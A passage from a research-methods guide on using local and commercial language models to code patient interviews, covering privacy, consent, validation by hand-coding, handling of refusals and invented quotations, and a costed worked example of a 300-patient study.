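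Disclosure can also disadvantage authors. The Commission cites research in which readers rated the quality of writing lower when they knew that AI had helped, and asks universities to prevent this. The evidence concerns writing, not analysis, but researchers who expect the same reaction to AI coding have a reason not to disclose it.

### Where the safeguards conflict

A local model keeps interviews away from providers, but small models can make more mistakes, as gpt-oss-20b did on discrimination in the refugee-camp test. A validation sample makes this much less of a problem, because the team can compensate for a weaker model by coding more interviews by hand.

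More hand-coding means more people read the interviews. People who grew up with a dialect are best placed to avoid mistaking it for anger, but they are also the most likely to know a participant. A team can look for coders who speak the dialect but live in another town, have them sign a confidentiality agreement, and let them work only on the university's computers. Some risk remains, but it seems worth taking.

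Publishing prompts and outputs lets others check the analysis, but prompts may include real passages from interviews as worked examples, and outputs often quote the interviews. Replacing the real passages before publication would protect participants, but the published prompt would then differ from the one that produced the results. It is better to invent the examples at the start and use them throughout. Raw outputs belong in a restricted archive with the transcripts.

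Using several models shows how much a finding depends on the configuration. If the models come from three companies, all three receive the interviews, and the consent form has to cover each of them. Running three models locally would not disclose the interviews to anyone else, so this privacy safeguard also makes it easier to compare results across models.

### One study from start to finish

Suppose the blood-pressure team plans a new study of 300 patients, 150 from group A and 150 from group B. It mainly wants to know whether the groups differ in how often they blame side effects for stopping their tablets. It also wants to compare 12 other reasons, such as cost and forgetfulness. The times below are invented but plausible.

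| Step | Decision | Safeguard | Cost | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics application | Where the model runs and what patients agree to | Local model; consent to AI analysis and to a restricted archive | 40 hours to set up the server | Approved plan; signed forms |
| Transcription | Who handles the recordings | Speech recognition on the same server; a person corrects each transcript and masks names | 150 hours | Corrected transcripts; date of deleting the audio |
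| Writing prompts | How to define each reason | 20 pilot interviews, separate from the 300; a public plan | 20 hours | Every prompt tried; dated plan |
| Hand-coding | How many interviews people code | All 300 for side effects; a random 100 for the other reasons | 187 hours | Method of selection; each coder's codes |
| Model coding | Which configurations to use | Six, all chosen in advance | 60 hours of computer time | Model files, software, settings and raw answers |
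| Analysis | Which estimates to report | Correction within each group; a check of every quotation | A few days | Scripts and their results |
| Publication | What to make public | Prompts and error rates in the paper; transcripts in the archive | Archive fees; slower access for readers | Dated deposit; name of a contact |

**Ethics application.** The team chooses a local model partly because it keeps the consent form simple. The form states that a program on the university's computers will help sort the interviews, that a few named researchers will read them, and that approved researchers may later check them in an archive.

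**Transcription.** Speech recognition may make more mistakes with group B's dialect, and the errors would carry over into every later step. The person who corrects the transcripts therefore listens to all the recordings, not just those whose transcripts look wrong. The team deletes the audio on the date it promised.

**Writing prompts.** The team writes a definition of each reason, with borderline cases, and tests it on the pilot interviews, because Desai and colleagues cite research in which detailed definitions sometimes lowered a model's performance. The model answers one question at a time, since *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found that asking about several criteria together changed many of the scores. The team then publishes its plan, which names two local models, three wordings of each question and one main configuration.

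**Hand-coding.** This is the most important decision. Suppose the true rate for a reason is 30% in both groups, and the model has the same error rates as in the earlier example of groups A and B. For any one reason, the team has these options:

| Method | Standard error of the gap between groups | Gap the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| People code 100 interviews, no model | 9.2 points | 26 points |
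| People code 100, the model codes all 300, the team corrects the result | 7.4 points | 21 points |
| People code all 300 | 5.3 points | 15 points |

For the main question, the team codes all 300 interviews by hand. This takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each, and no model could make the estimate more precise. A second coder also codes 60 of the interviews, which takes another 20 hours, so that the team can report how well human coders agree.

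The model is more useful for the other 12 reasons. Coding them all by hand would take a further 40 minutes per interview, or 200 hours, while coding a random 50 interviews from each group takes 67 hours. The coders finish before they see any of the model's answers, so the answers cannot influence them. Including the 40 hours of set-up and the 20 hours of pilot coding, the team saves about 73 hours, or roughly two weeks of one person's work, but gets less precise results. With 300 interviews, a team could reasonably decide not to use a model at all, but with 3,000 it would save around 1,900 hours on these 12 reasons.

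The same arithmetic shows how much extra work privacy requires. A stronger commercial model that found 95% of true cases and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would cut the standard error from 7.4 to 6.3 points. To match that precision with the local model, the team would have to hand-code about 60 more interviews, which takes around 40 hours. That seems worthwhile for interviews about hidden illness, although a team without a server might reasonably choose a contract with zero data retention instead.

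**Model coding.** Six configurations, 12 questions and 300 interviews require 21,600 requests, or 60 hours at ten seconds each. The team processes interviews from both groups in random order and keeps every raw answer. It counts refusals separately for each group. It doesn't drop refusals or repeat a question until the model answers, two practices Desai and colleagues found in published papers. If the model refuses more often in one group, people code those interviews.

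**Analysis.** The team corrects each estimate within each group and reports the result from the main configuration alongside the range across all six. Because it compares 12 other reasons, it lowers the significance threshold for them from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A short script searches the transcripts for the exact words of every quotation the model supplied, which catches invented quotations in seconds. A person still has to check that the paper reflects what the patient meant.

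In the paper, the team reports which models it used, when and on whose computers, and gives the error rates for groups A and B separately. Before including a quotation, the team considers whether the patient's employer would recognise it. The team publishes the prompts, because their examples are invented, but puts the transcripts, hand codes and raw answers in the restricted archive on the day it submits the paper. It also names a contact at the university's data office, because the doctoral student who ran the model may have left by the time another team asks to check the codes.
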